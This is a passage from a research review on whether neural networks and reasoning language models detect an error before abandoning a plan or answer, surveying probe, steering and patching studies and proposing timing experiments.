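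HRM also abandons correct answers. Ren and Liu gave it Sudokus with only one row or even one cell missing. It often found the solution within a few steps and then replaced it with a wrong one, and it was stable on only about 75 percent of these puzzles. In these cases the first answer was correct, so there was no failure to detect. Training on a mixture of hard and simplified puzzles solved the problem, which suggests that HRM had not learned to leave a finished grid unchanged.

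They conclude that HRM is guessing, while Rodrigues and Kang describe it as gradually refining a solution while taking the puzzle's rules into account. The evidence for gradual refinement consists largely of averages, which can hide sudden jumps. But a jump is not necessarily a guess, since a network might also change its answer suddenly because it had just detected a conflict.

The order of detection and replacement is even harder to test in mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM had a valid route in 24.7 percent of mazes at the first reading and 88.7 percent after one more update, then levelled off near 93 percent. More than nine-tenths of the improvement came in that single update, so one reading per step can barely show which came first. Some of the early routes may also have been unfinished rather than wrong. One of the maze probes is called "is_dead_end", but it reads whether a square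 has exactly one open neighbour, which is a fixed feature of the maze rather than a failed route. Its accuracy was 96.6 percent at both the first and the last step.

### Errors introduced on purpose

Researchers who introduce an error themselves don't have to infer when the answer went wrong. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, while training a looped model to find the values of variables in linked equations. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 0 follows 22. Each pass through the loop solves the equations that depend on the previous pass's results. The model then converts its state into explicit symbols, including a number for each variable it has solved. The researchers occasionally replaced some of these numbers at random, and the model had to repair them.

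The trained model can correct an error in the next pass. It solved nearly all problems with up to 128 variables, although it had trained on problems with at most 32. Repair worked only when the repeated block had four layers; with two, it brought no significant improvement. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers to identify and correct earlier errors before it does the current calculation.

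That would be detection before retraction, but they offer it only as an intuitive explanation. Their detailed layer-by-layer analysis used a two-layer model that had not been trained to repair errors, so it is unknown whether or where the four-layer model detects an error.

The model could also repair errors without detecting them. If it recalculated every variable on every pass, it would replace a wrong number without checking it. The extra layers would still help, because the model would have to correct the number before using it in the next equation during the same pass.

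An experiment could test whether the model detects the error or simply recalculates the value. Suppose a variable is defined as 20 + 2, and after pass 5 a researcher changes its stored value from 22 to 9. Because the model corrects errors within one pass, the researcher has to track the order of events across layers. If the model detects the error, some activity should mark the mismatch between the 9 and the equation before 22 becomes readable again. If it simply recalculates, 22 should return without such activity. A good control is the equation 20 + 12, whose correct result modulo 23 is 9. The stored number is then the same in both runs but wrong in only one. The researcher could also copy the suspected mismatch activity into the control run and see whether the model then changes the correct 9.

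Random errors like these may be easier to repair than a model's own mistakes. Repeating the calculation removes a number that a researcher inserted, but it may reproduce a mistake that came from the calculation itself.

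## What happens inside a language model before it writes that it is going back?

Researchers can often find signs in a model's activations that it is about to write "wait", but no study has shown that these signs usually represent a detected error. The clearest error signal so far comes from a model that was told to check its answers.

When a model writes out its reasoning, its provisional answer may change some time before it writes a retraction, or may not change at all. If the model writes "So the total is 42. Wait, I forgot the second box", a researcher therefore can't time the change from the word "wait" alone.

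### Most "waits" after an answer retract nothing

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested three 32-billion-parameter models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They marked every sentence where a model reached an answer and could plausibly have stopped. The models gave about eight such answers per run, but 84 to 89 percent of runs contained only one distinct answer. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" immediately followed at least half of the answers before the last one.

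Most of these words therefore introduced a check that ended in the same answer. A researcher who counted each one as a retraction would mostly be timing events in which the answer stayed the same. But the count leaves out changes made mid-calculation, when a model may drop a method or an intermediate value before it has an answer. "Wait" may mark real retractions more often at that stage.

Errors do make "wait" more likely. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of a correct solution, or the same beginning with one arithmetic error, and looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. A version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning wrote "wait" after 73.7 percent of the beginnings with an error and 25.4 percent of those without.

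The chance that a "wait" follows an error depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 beginnings contain an error. The model would write "wait" after about 74 of those and about 229 of the 900 correct ones, so only about a quarter of its "waits" would follow an error. Training also changes these rates. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 47.1 percent of beginnings with an error and 19.9 percent of correct ones, so a researcher would have to measure the rates again for each model.

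### The word can lag behind the change

Some of the lag comes from grammar. About 89 percent of the "waits" that Kou and colleagues counted in OLMo-3 opened a sentence, and *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that the token before a word like "wait" is often a full stop or a closing bracket. If the provisional answer changes in the middle of a sentence, the model will probably finish the sentence before it writes "wait".

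Dating the retraction by the word adds this lag to the lead time:

$$t_{\text{wait}} - t_{\text{failure signal}} = \underbrace{(t_{\text{retraction}} - t_{\text{failure signal}})}_{\text{lead time}} + \underbrace{(t_{\text{wait}} - t_{\text{retraction}})}_{\text{lag}}$$

Suppose the provisional answer changes at token 98, a failure signal begins at token 100, and the model writes "wait" at token 106. The signal's apparent lead is +6 tokens, measured against "wait", but its true lead is −2 because it begins two tokens after the answer changes.

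In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how written backtracking relates to internal changes in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from the activations up to any point. Another language model labelled the paragraphs in which the reasoning model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. The researchers then found where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percent from one paragraph to the next, and checked whether a labelled paragraph followed within ten paragraphs.

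For DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one, as we would expect if the model wrote them after the shift had occurred. The pattern disappeared on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsiderations seemed to come before the shift on both sets of questions. The results changed substantially when the researchers used other windows and thresholds.

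So there is no standard lag to subtract, and the failure signal can come before or after the word "wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) likewise finds "waits" both before and after an answer's probability jumps. When the word comes first, the model may have started a routine check and found the error only while carrying it out. The failure signal would then appear between "wait" and the retraction, and a researcher who stopped recording at "wait" would miss it.

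Boppana and colleagues' measurements are too coarse to show whether the internal change or the written reversal came first in a single case, because a paragraph can contain many tokens and their window covers ten paragraphs. Their probe was also trained on final answers, so it may detect the new answer early, as could the Sokoban probes that were trained on later moves.

Their evidence that written changes of mind reflect real uncertainty is better, though they overstate it in their abstract by claiming that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. They separated out the DeepSeek-R1 runs in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. Those runs had 0.020 labelled events per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the others. Written changes of mind were thus a little over twice as common in the less certain runs, but they also occurred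 in runs where the probe's confidence stayed high.

### A direction from the sentence before

If the word comes late, the activations before it are a natural place to look next. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model made by further training Llama 3.1 8B on written reasoning.

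Researchers collected a language model's reasoning on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o label the sentences in which the model backtracked. They averaged the model's activations at a fixed distance before those sentences, then subtracted the average over all sampled positions. They steered the model with the resulting direction as it wrote to see whether it backtracked more.

The direction worked best when it was taken from layer 10 of the model's 32, at 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began. This window usually covers the beginning of the preceding sentence. A direction taken at the backtracking itself induced less backtracking.

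Many disturbances might make a model write "wait", so Ward and colleagues compared the direction with five others:

| What they added to the activations | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| The average activation | Pushing towards a typical state |
| Random noise | Any disturbance at all |
| A scaled copy of the current activation | Larger activations in general |
| A direction for deductive steps | Any direction tied to a type of reasoning |
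| A direction for setting up the problem | The same, for another type |

The backtracking direction had a much larger effect than any of these. But noise also made the model write "wait" more often, and the text seemed to the researchers to stay coherent and actually backtrack more. The model may therefore write "wait" partly as a general response to unusual activations, whether or not a plan has failed.

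The researchers measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", a measure that becomes less reliable under strong steering. GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences picked out by keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48 percent at the highest strength tested. When the researchers read sentences themselves, they judged about 83 percent to be backtracking. The direction probably does induce backtracking, but some of the extra "waits" may appear without it.

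A similar direction exists in the original Llama model, which doesn't backtrack. Ward and colleagues ran that model on the same text and calculated the direction from its activations. The result had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the reasoning model's version, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Both versions made the reasoning model backtrack but didn't have this effect on the original model. Further training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

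What it represents is unclear. The version from the original model doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", which suggests that it represents something more abstract than those words. It could represent doubt, a mismatch in the text, or a property of sentences that tend to come before a check, such as those that state a result.

### What the early position supports

Ward and colleagues argue that because the direction comes from positions before the backtracking, it is probably causally relevant to the decision to backtrack. The position alone is weak evidence for this. If the sentence before a backtrack usually states a result, such as "So the total is 42," activity that marks such sentences would appear about ten tokens before "wait". It would appear just as early in runs where the next word is "therefore" and the model carries on.

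The steering is evidence that the direction plays a causal role, and this evidence would be just as good if the direction had come from any other position. But Ward and colleagues added the direction throughout the text the model generated, so their result doesn't show that a brief rise in this activity causes a "wait" about ten tokens later. A researcher could test that by adding the direction only at the start of one sentence and checking whether "wait" follows at its end. Removing the direction from the sentences before natural backtracks would show whether the model needs it to backtrack.

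The window of 13 to 8 tokens is the distance at which an *average* over many backtracks produced the most useful direction, and it isn't a lead time either. Sentences differ in length, so the same distance falls near the beginning of one sentence and in the middle of another.

Single runs may not have a clear onset. When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, it was active across much of the text. Sometimes it was active and no backtracking followed, and sometimes the model backtracked without it. A threshold rule would find an onset before nearly every "wait" simply because the direction is active so often. The direction also produced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and they suspect that it is one of several influences that act together.

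The direction's early position may even be evidence that it isn't a failure signal. A model can't check the text of a result it hasn't written yet, and the window usually falls near the beginning of the sentence before the backtrack. If that sentence contains the mistake, the direction is more likely to be a forecast, perhaps based on how uncertain the calculation already was. It could still be a failure signal if the mistake was in an earlier sentence, or if the model had worked out the result internally before writing it. Ward and colleagues' labels can't distinguish these cases because they mark where the model backtracked, not where its reasoning went wrong.

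### Features active just before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same model at the last token before "wait". They trained a *crosscoder*, which breaks down the activations of two related models into a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their crosscoder had 32,768 features and used activations from the original and reasoning models after layer 15.

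To find the relevant ones, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if they switched off each feature:

$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid \text{feature } j \text{ off})$$

A positive score means the feature promotes "wait", and a negative score means it suppresses the word. They averaged each feature's scores over 620 pieces of reasoning that ended just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 features with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

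They then steered with each of these 100 features at ten strengths, starting from the token before "wait" in a single example. Strengthening a feature that promotes "wait" often made the model repeat the word, and steering in the opposite direction made it disappear. Their best guess is that these features contribute to producing the word "wait" itself, but they could not tell whether the features also trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

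Features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects, such as making the model return to its first approach or give its final answer. This makes sense, because a model is less likely to write "wait" when it is about to conclude or to start again using different words.

None of this shows that any of the features represents an error. Troitskii and colleagues selected them for their effect on one word, without checking whether the reasoning before it was wrong. A feature that represents a coming change of topic would also have met their criterion. Steering with one of the selected features made the model start discussing the latest news in the middle of a problem about prime numbers.

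That problem was also the only example in their main steering experiment. The original "wait" in it did not follow an error, so there was no failed answer for a feature to detect. The task was to find three primes that add up to 100. The model had already found a correct answer, 2, 19 and 79, and wrote "wait" to check for other combinations.

They also tried four features on 100 competition-style mathematics problems, steering with each for the first 100 tokens. Accuracy fell from 81 to 61 percent with the feature that promotes "wait" and stayed between 79 and 84 percent with the other three. The drop doesn't show what the feature represents, because a false error alarm and a meaningless interruption could both disrupt a correct solution.

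In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined supposed reasoning features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to crosscoders but usually cover one model. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. They point out that strengthening a feature that only detects "wait" can make a model write the word more often, even if the feature does not represent backtracking. They did not test Troitskii and colleagues' features, but the same explanation fits many of those that promote "wait".

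The pairs of solutions that Kou and colleagues used would provide a better test. A researcher could stop the correct and faulty copies of a solution at the same token and compare a feature's activity in each. A feature that represents the error should be more active in the faulty copy even when the model continues without writing "wait". If the feature is active in both copies, but only before "wait", it represents the coming word or the change of course.

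Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, come closer to this. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and selected runs that reached the right final answer without correcting the reasoning. They then subtracted the average activations of error-free runs from those of the selected runs. The words closest to the resulting direction included "wrongly" and "Nope" in one model and "Wait" in another, and adding the direction made models better at finding mistakes. The direction is a good candidate for an error signal, but they took it from the tokens of the final answer, after the reasoning had ended. It isn't known whether the signal also rises before a written "wait".

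### Low confidence is a reason to check

Cheng and colleagues found a signal that relates more to the model's confidence in its answer than to the word it writes next. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer in its reasoning. They then calculated the direction in the model's activations that separates high ratings from low ones, and added or subtracted it at the last token of an answer. In the version of DeepSeek-R1 they tested, subtracting it raised the probability of a word like "wait" coming next by 40 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 34 points. The other two models responded similarly.

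They also calculated a direction from the model's behaviour, by comparing answers after which it stopped with answers after which it continued. This direction changed the probability of "wait" about as much as the other direction did, but had little effect on the confidence ratings. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. A direction can therefore control whether a model goes back while having little to do with how the model rates its answer, and this could also be true of the direction Ward and colleagues found.

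A model can have low confidence in an answer without having detected a failure. A person who is unsure of a sum will check it, and usually finds that it was right. Uncertainty would also fit the large majority of runs in which the models proposed one answer again and again. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that activity along a reflection direction correlates with uncertainty and that many reflections are redundant. If low confidence prompts the check, a model would often write "wait" first and then check its answer, and a failure signal would appear only if the check found an error.

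Cheng and colleagues also leave open whether models naturally use this direction as strongly as the steering does. In two of the three models, activity along it was higher when the model was about to stop. In the third, a version of DeepSeek-R1, this activity had no correlation with stopping, even though steering with the direction was very effective.

None of these studies measures confidence token by token up to a retraction. *The Value Axis* (2026) follows a signal of being on the right track in runs with and without backtracking, but averages it over bands of 500 tokens, which is too coarse to show whether the signal changed before or after the model wrote "wait".

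### A verdict that is readable at the newline

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of a signal about the error itself in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions and told it to answer without any reasoning. In a new prompt, they gave the model the question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to judge the answer correct or incorrect with a single letter. In a third prompt, they gave it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked what it now believed the correct answer was.

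The model accepted 98 percent of its correct answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones, so when it rejected an answer, that answer was usually wrong.

The researchers looked at the activations at the line break, or *newline*, directly after the answer. Information moves only to later tokens, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to verify. Even so, a probe on layer 30 of 62 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers, it scored 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its answer tokens.

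The probe predicts the model's verdict on the answer. Its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of that verdict, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. That suits the timing test, because errors the model never detects shouldn't produce a failure signal.

The verdict also predicted whether the model would change a wrong answer:

| Verdict on a wrong answer | Answer changed afterwards |
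|---|---|
| "Wrong" (the model flagged the error) | 97 percent |
| "Correct" (the model missed the error) | 27 percent |

The 27 percent matters because the model missed far more errors than it flagged. Of the 856 wrong answers it changed, it had first called about 38 percent correct. A researcher who used the written verdict as the failure signal would have to record these changes as retractions without a failure signal.

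Among the wrong answers that the model had accepted, a probe of its activity at the newline predicted which ones it would later change with an AUROC of 0.867. Its stated confidence and token probabilities predicted this little better than chance. This suggests that for some of these answers the model had an internal signal of error, which may have been too weak to change its verdict but strong enough to lead it to change the answer later.

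The model's new answer was correct only about a third of the time, whether or not it had flagged an error.

### Which positions affect the verdict

To test whether the newline activity influences the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 questions. They replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so the model no longer had the answer to judge. The model's sensitivity to errors, measured as *d′*, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time.

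| Position restored | Best layer | Sensitivity recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | About 100 percent |
| Newline | 30 | About 74 percent |
| Next token after the newline | None | None |
| Ninth token after the newline | None | None |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | About 107 percent |

Restoring the activity at the newline is therefore enough to bring back most of the model's ability to detect errors. The layers where restoring had the greatest effect also suggest that the evaluation begins at the answer, continues at the newline and reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict. However, the evaluation could have begun in an earlier layer at each position.

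A probe can predict the verdict from the two tokens in the middle of the table, which come before it, but restoring them has no effect. They probably contain a copy of information that reaches the verdict by another path. Any timing test could therefore mislead a researcher, because an accurate signal that comes before the verdict may have no detectable influence on it.

The newline isn't essential either. When the researchers replaced its activations with an average, sensitivity barely changed. Doing the same to the answer's last token eliminated sensitivity in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, sensitivity was 0.82 with only the answer's last token replaced and 0.31 with both replaced, so the two positions seem to hold some of the same information. These results also limit what the failed restorations show, because a position can contribute to a verdict without being able to produce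 it alone.

Kumaran and colleagues used patching to show that newline activity affects the model's verdict, but they did not copy that activity from one question to another and check whether the model then changed its answer. So far, newline activity is only known to correlate with the new answer.

### The prompt decides the order

The prompts in this experiment ask for an answer, then a verdict, then a second answer, so every written change of answer has to follow a written verdict. A positive lead for the verdict is therefore not evidence of the order the model would follow on its own.

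The third prompt also repeats the verdict to the model. Reading its own statement that an answer is wrong could easily lead the model to give a different one, whatever it computed earlier, so some of the 97 percent may reflect consistency with the text. Changing the verdict in the third prompt would show how much. If the prompt said that the model had accepted the answers it had flagged, and the model still replaced most of them, that would suggest the internal evaluation accounts for more of the effect.

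The newline signal depends less on the instructions, because it is present before the request to verify. But it is not known whether the signal appears before or after the model internally changes its answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the evaluation can shift the model's preferences so that it no longer favours its first answer. If so, the model may already favour another answer at the newline, and the failure signal and the retraction could be parts of the same event. Finding out would require reading both the verdict and the favoured answer at the newline and at the tokens and layers around it.

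Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use this kind of signal to trigger backtracking. They cite Ward and colleagues, but the two findings are hard to reconcile. The newline signal appears once an answer is complete, while the direction Ward and colleagues found works best when taken from the start of the sentence before the backtrack. Neither Gemma 3 nor the smaller model in which Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment is a reasoning model, and both answered without written reasoning.

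The suggestion could be tested in a reasoning model that writes freely, without being told to check its work. A researcher would insert an arithmetic error into half of the solutions and read an error probe at every token from that point on. The researcher would also stop the model at each token and make it state the value it is currently using, which would show when it drops the wrong value even if it never writes "wait". Comparing the two records would show whether the model drops the value before or after the error probe responds.

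## What does it mean when the plan changes before any failure signal?

A failure signal that begins after the plan has changed can't have triggered the change. The network may still have detected the failure earlier, because a probe can respond late or miss the relevant activity. Or the plan may have changed for a reason unrelated to failure.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose a network plans to take the left corridor of a maze. The plan runs into a wall at tick 4 and collapses at tick 6, but the failure probe doesn't respond until tick 8, so the lead time is −2 ticks.

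The failure probe may be less sensitive than the plan probe, which would make the failure signal seem to start late. If the lead turns positive once the researcher matches the probes' sensitivity, the measurement caused the reversed order. If the lead stays at −2, the researcher has to look for another explanation.

A more sensitive probe won't help if the network represents the failure in a form that the probe can't read. The researcher can look for such a representation without knowing its form by running the network on two mazes that differ only in whether the left corridor is blocked. At tick 5, just before the plan would collapse, the researcher copies all the activity around the end of the corridor from the blocked-maze run into the open-maze run. If the plan then collapses and the probe still detects no failure, the copied activity contained something that the probe missed. That could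 be just the wall, so the researcher also tests what happens when only a wall is added to the picture of the open maze. If the copied activity represented the failure, the plan should collapse sooner than it does with the added wall, because a network that receives only a wall still has to work out that its plan runs into it.

A rival plan may also have won because it was stronger, as in the winner-takes-all competition in the Sokoban network. If so, weakening the rival should let the leftward plan survive, even though that plan runs into a wall. Strengthening the rival should displace a leftward plan just as easily whether or not the plan works.

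The switch may instead be habitual. A language model may have learned to try something new every few sentences, much as a SAT solver restarts after a set number of conflicts. Habitual switches should be equally common whether the current plan is sound or has failed, and whether the rival plan is strong or weak.

Finally, the network may mark a plan as failed *because* it has already dropped it. A researcher can test this by steering the network into dropping a sound plan, which should still produce the failure signal, and by holding a failed plan in place, which should prevent the signal. This explanation doesn't cover why the network dropped the plan, so it needs to be combined with another, such as competition or habit. Unlike the other four explanations, it also can't apply when no failure signal ever appears.

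Retractions in the same network may have different explanations, so the researcher should run these tests on many retractions instead of looking for one explanation for all of them.

### "Waits" that come after the answer has changed

Language models provide a visible example of a late comment. *Oops, Wait* compares two models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples of written reasoning, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. The researchers cut off each model's reasoning at many points, made it answer, and calculated the probability of the correct answer. This probability often rose suddenly. They placed the jump where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

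They then classified each "wait" as a "rethink" if it came before the jump or a "recall" if it came after. Recall waits often introduce a double-check.

A recall wait can't have triggered the jump, because a word in a model's output can affect only what the model computes afterwards. But the internal activity that led the model to write "wait" may have begun before the jump and contributed to it. A recall wait could also trigger a smaller change later, which the method would miss because it marks only the largest rise in each run. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct answer, so they know when it rose but not when the model dropped a wrong answer.

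The study gives no overall split between the two kinds of wait, but s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink waits as R1-32B and a similar number of recall waits. A rethink wait in R1-32B was about four times as likely as one in s1.1-32B to precede a rise of more than 80 percent within the next 384 tokens. In s1.1-32B, only 1.6 percent of rethink waits preceded a rise close to 100 percent. So most of the waits that came early enough to cause a rise probably did not cause one.

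Some of them look habitual. The researchers measured how likely each model was to begin a new paragraph with "wait":

| Model | Runs with a correct answer | Runs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 15.4 percent | 25.8 percent |
| s1.1-32B | 8.2 percent | 10.5 percent |

In s1.1-32B, the word depended much less on whether the reasoning was going wrong. The researchers suggest that models trained on so few examples learn to use such words often without learning when to use them. When the researchers blocked the words most associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively", R1-32B's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent, while s1.1-32B's rose from 70.2 to 71.2 percent. This fits their explanation, although the blocked words also included "if" and "in", which have little to do with changing course.

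### Correct answers after uncorrected errors

A model can also change its answer without writing anything about a failure. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the start of a solution to each problem, ending in an arithmetic error, and had reasoning models continue from there. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from this error and concluded in its reasoning that she earns $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18.

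On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, three R1 models often corrected the error silently, giving the correct final answer but leaving the error in their reasoning. They did this in 55 to 78 percent of cases and corrected the error openly in under 6 percent. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected it openly in 42.7 percent of cases and silently in 20.1 percent.

A researcher who relied on the text would record the change from $20 to $18 as a retraction without a failure signal, much like the answers that Gemma 3 changed after calling them correct. Phan and colleagues argue that the models detected the error internally. They considered two other possibilities: that the models had memorised the answers, or that they ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. The table gives the share of silent recoveries in each of their tests:

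| Condition | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 55.1 percent | 77.4 percent | 74.0 percent |
| New problems with different numbers and names | 68.5 percent | 71.2 percent | 71.6 percent |
| Question hidden | 41.4 percent | 62.0 percent | 66.8 percent |
| Final answer had to begin "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6 percent | 55.3 percent | 62.6 percent |
| Reasoning ended right after the error | 67.3 percent | 77.6 percent | 80.1 percent |

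The new problems are good evidence against memorisation, because the models could not have seen these answers in training.

The evidence that the model didn't just solve the problem again is weaker. When the researchers hid the question, the reasoning still mentioned the three eggs Janet eats and the four she bakes with. The model could therefore add 3 and 4 again without detecting that 6 was wrong, and its final answer did include the sum 3 + 4 = 7. Recalculation would also easily explain why the R1 models recovered slightly more often when their reasoning ended right after the error, before they had reached a wrong conclusion. The same doubt applies to the looped model that repaired planted numbers.

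Planted errors may also be unusually easy to repair. On the original GSM8K problems, without planted errors, R1-8B's reasoning ended in a wrong answer 17.5 percent of the time, and the model recovered in about one in nine of those cases.

Phan and colleagues found an error direction they call a "critique vector", but it can't show whether detection came first, because they averaged over all the tokens of the final answer. The model has already written "7" by the end of that answer, so the average would include an error signal whether it came before, during or after the recovery.

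Phan and colleagues also checked whether recovered runs differ from error-free ones only because they contain faulty text. A probe trained to separate the two recognised at least 98.6 percent of new recovered runs. It also labelled as recovered 64 to 68 percent of runs that contained a planted error but ended in a wrong answer. They consider this close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but it means the supposed sign of recovery was present in about two-thirds of the runs that did not recover. The probe may be responding partly to the planted error itself, or the models may often detect an error and still fail to correct it.

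Steering shows more clearly that the vector can affect recovery. In Qwen3-4B, adding it raised accuracy on the problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. But the researchers applied it at every step, so the result doesn't show when similar activity normally arises. A better test of which comes first would measure this activity at each token, starting at the end of the reasoning, and compare when it begins with when "7" first becomes readable from the activations.

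### How to count retractions when nothing has failed

All of these cases would be easier to interpret if the researcher knew whether the abandoned plan could still have worked. *ARBOR* provides this information for the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A language model labels what each step does. A program then uses these labels to build the tree of branches and, at each switch, checks whether the branch that Qwen3-8B leaves could still have worked.

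Combining this label with a failure probe would sort the retractions into four groups:

| Branch the model left | Failure signal before the retraction | No failure signal before it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Possible detection | A reversed or missing order to explain |
| Could still work | False alarm | No failure to detect |

Without the label, a researcher would count both cells in the right-hand column as missed detections. Nobody has yet combined the two measurements, but *ARBOR* shows how common each kind of branch is. The model left a dead branch in 50 percent of switches marked by a word such as "alternatively" and in 61 percent of switches that the program found from the tree. In the other 39 to 50 percent, there was no dead end to detect.

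A model can leave a dead branch by luck, so these shares are not detection rates. They also include many minor moves from one part of the tree to another. *ARBOR* separately counts cases where the model abandons a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution. This happened at least once in 44 percent of runs on the logic puzzles, 60 percent on the 24 Game and 38 percent on the planning problems.

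In one 24 Game, the numbers were 1, 7, 8 and 12. The model proposed 12 × 2, tried to make 2 from 1 and 7, and soon moved on to combining 8 and 12. It never rejected 12 × 2, which would have worked, since 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

For two of the tasks, the researchers also recorded whether and when the model rejected the abandoned branch in writing:

| When the model rejected the branch | Logic puzzles | 24 Game |
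|---|---|---|
| Before leaving it | 6.2 percent | 6.6 percent |
| In the same step | 0.0 percent | 7.9 percent |
| Later | 10.1 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Never | 83.7 percent | 82.3 percent |

In some cases, the model wrote that it rejected a branch only after it had moved on, so the reversed order is visible in the text. In many more cases, it never wrote a rejection. This suggests that the model usually moved on without deciding that the branch had failed, although it could have rejected the branch internally without writing so.

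The model later returned to 43 percent of the branches it had abandoned in the logic puzzles and 71 percent in the 24 Game. When it had wrongly rejected a workable branch, it returned in only 21 percent of cases in the logic puzzles and 18 percent in the 24 Game. An abandoned branch therefore seems more like a route that A* sets aside for a better-scoring one than like a failed plan.

Individual labels are less reliable than these percentages make them look. Four researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged abandonments and confirmed only 32 percent. In the rest, they judged either that the model had not really left the branch or that the branch could no longer have worked. A timing study should therefore have people check the labels before counting a retraction as one without a failure.

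### People can correct an error without noticing it

In people, too, a correction can come before any report of an error. Rabbitt (1966) timed responses in tasks with four or ten choices and found that people corrected their errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people took an average of 179 milliseconds to correct an error. Muscle activity begins at least 70 milliseconds before a key press registers, so these corrections were under way about 110 milliseconds after the error.

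Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, recorded muscle activity in both thumbs while people pressed one of two buttons. Sometimes the wrong thumb tensed briefly, too weakly to press its button, before the correct thumb responded. Participants noticed only about a third of these partial errors, even though they had corrected all of them. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found something similar in typing. In two experiments, typists reported no error in 19 and 10 percent of the trials in which they had used the backspace key. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because unreported errors would then have been most common in the middle of words, and they were not.

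People's reports are a late and incomplete measure of whether they detected an error. Earlier work that Rochet and colleagues cite found that partial errors produce an early brain response to errors but not a later response linked to awareness. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* likewise suggests that an automatic process registers the error first and awareness develops afterwards. A researcher who timed only the reports would therefore wrongly conclude that people had corrected these partial errors without detecting them. The word "wait" may be a similarly late and incomplete measure of detection in a language model.

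The correction may also start without a separate failure signal. Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee vote, according to *Metacognition in human decision-making*. A person may respond after the first few votes, and as more come in, the majority shifts to the correct response and the mistake becomes apparent. The correct response could then win because it has more support, and the same votes could produce the sense of having made an error.

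### What a reversed order rules out

If the plan still changes first after the researcher has matched the two readouts, the measured failure signal did not trigger that retraction. This conclusion is firm, but it applies only to that signal and that retraction. An earlier signal in another form may have triggered the retraction, and in other runs the measured signal may come first and trigger retractions.

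A missing signal rules out less. It shows at most that the network can drop a plan without activity that this probe can read.

A signal that comes too late to trigger a retraction may still be useful, for example by preventing the network from returning to the same plan. Qwen3-8B's tendency not to return to branches it had rejected would fit this, although *ARBOR* measured only the text. A researcher could test the idea by removing the late signal each time it appears. If the network then returns to the failed plan more often, the signal helps prevent those returns.

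## How much does it prove that the failure signal came first?

The order alone proves fairly little. A failure signal must come before a retraction to trigger it, but it could also come first by coincidence or because something else caused both. To find out whether the signal triggers the retraction, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the retraction changes with it.

### Three causal structures with the same lead time

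Suppose a plan to go down the left corridor runs into the wall at tick 4, the failure signal begins at tick 6, and the plan collapses at tick 8. The lead time is +2.

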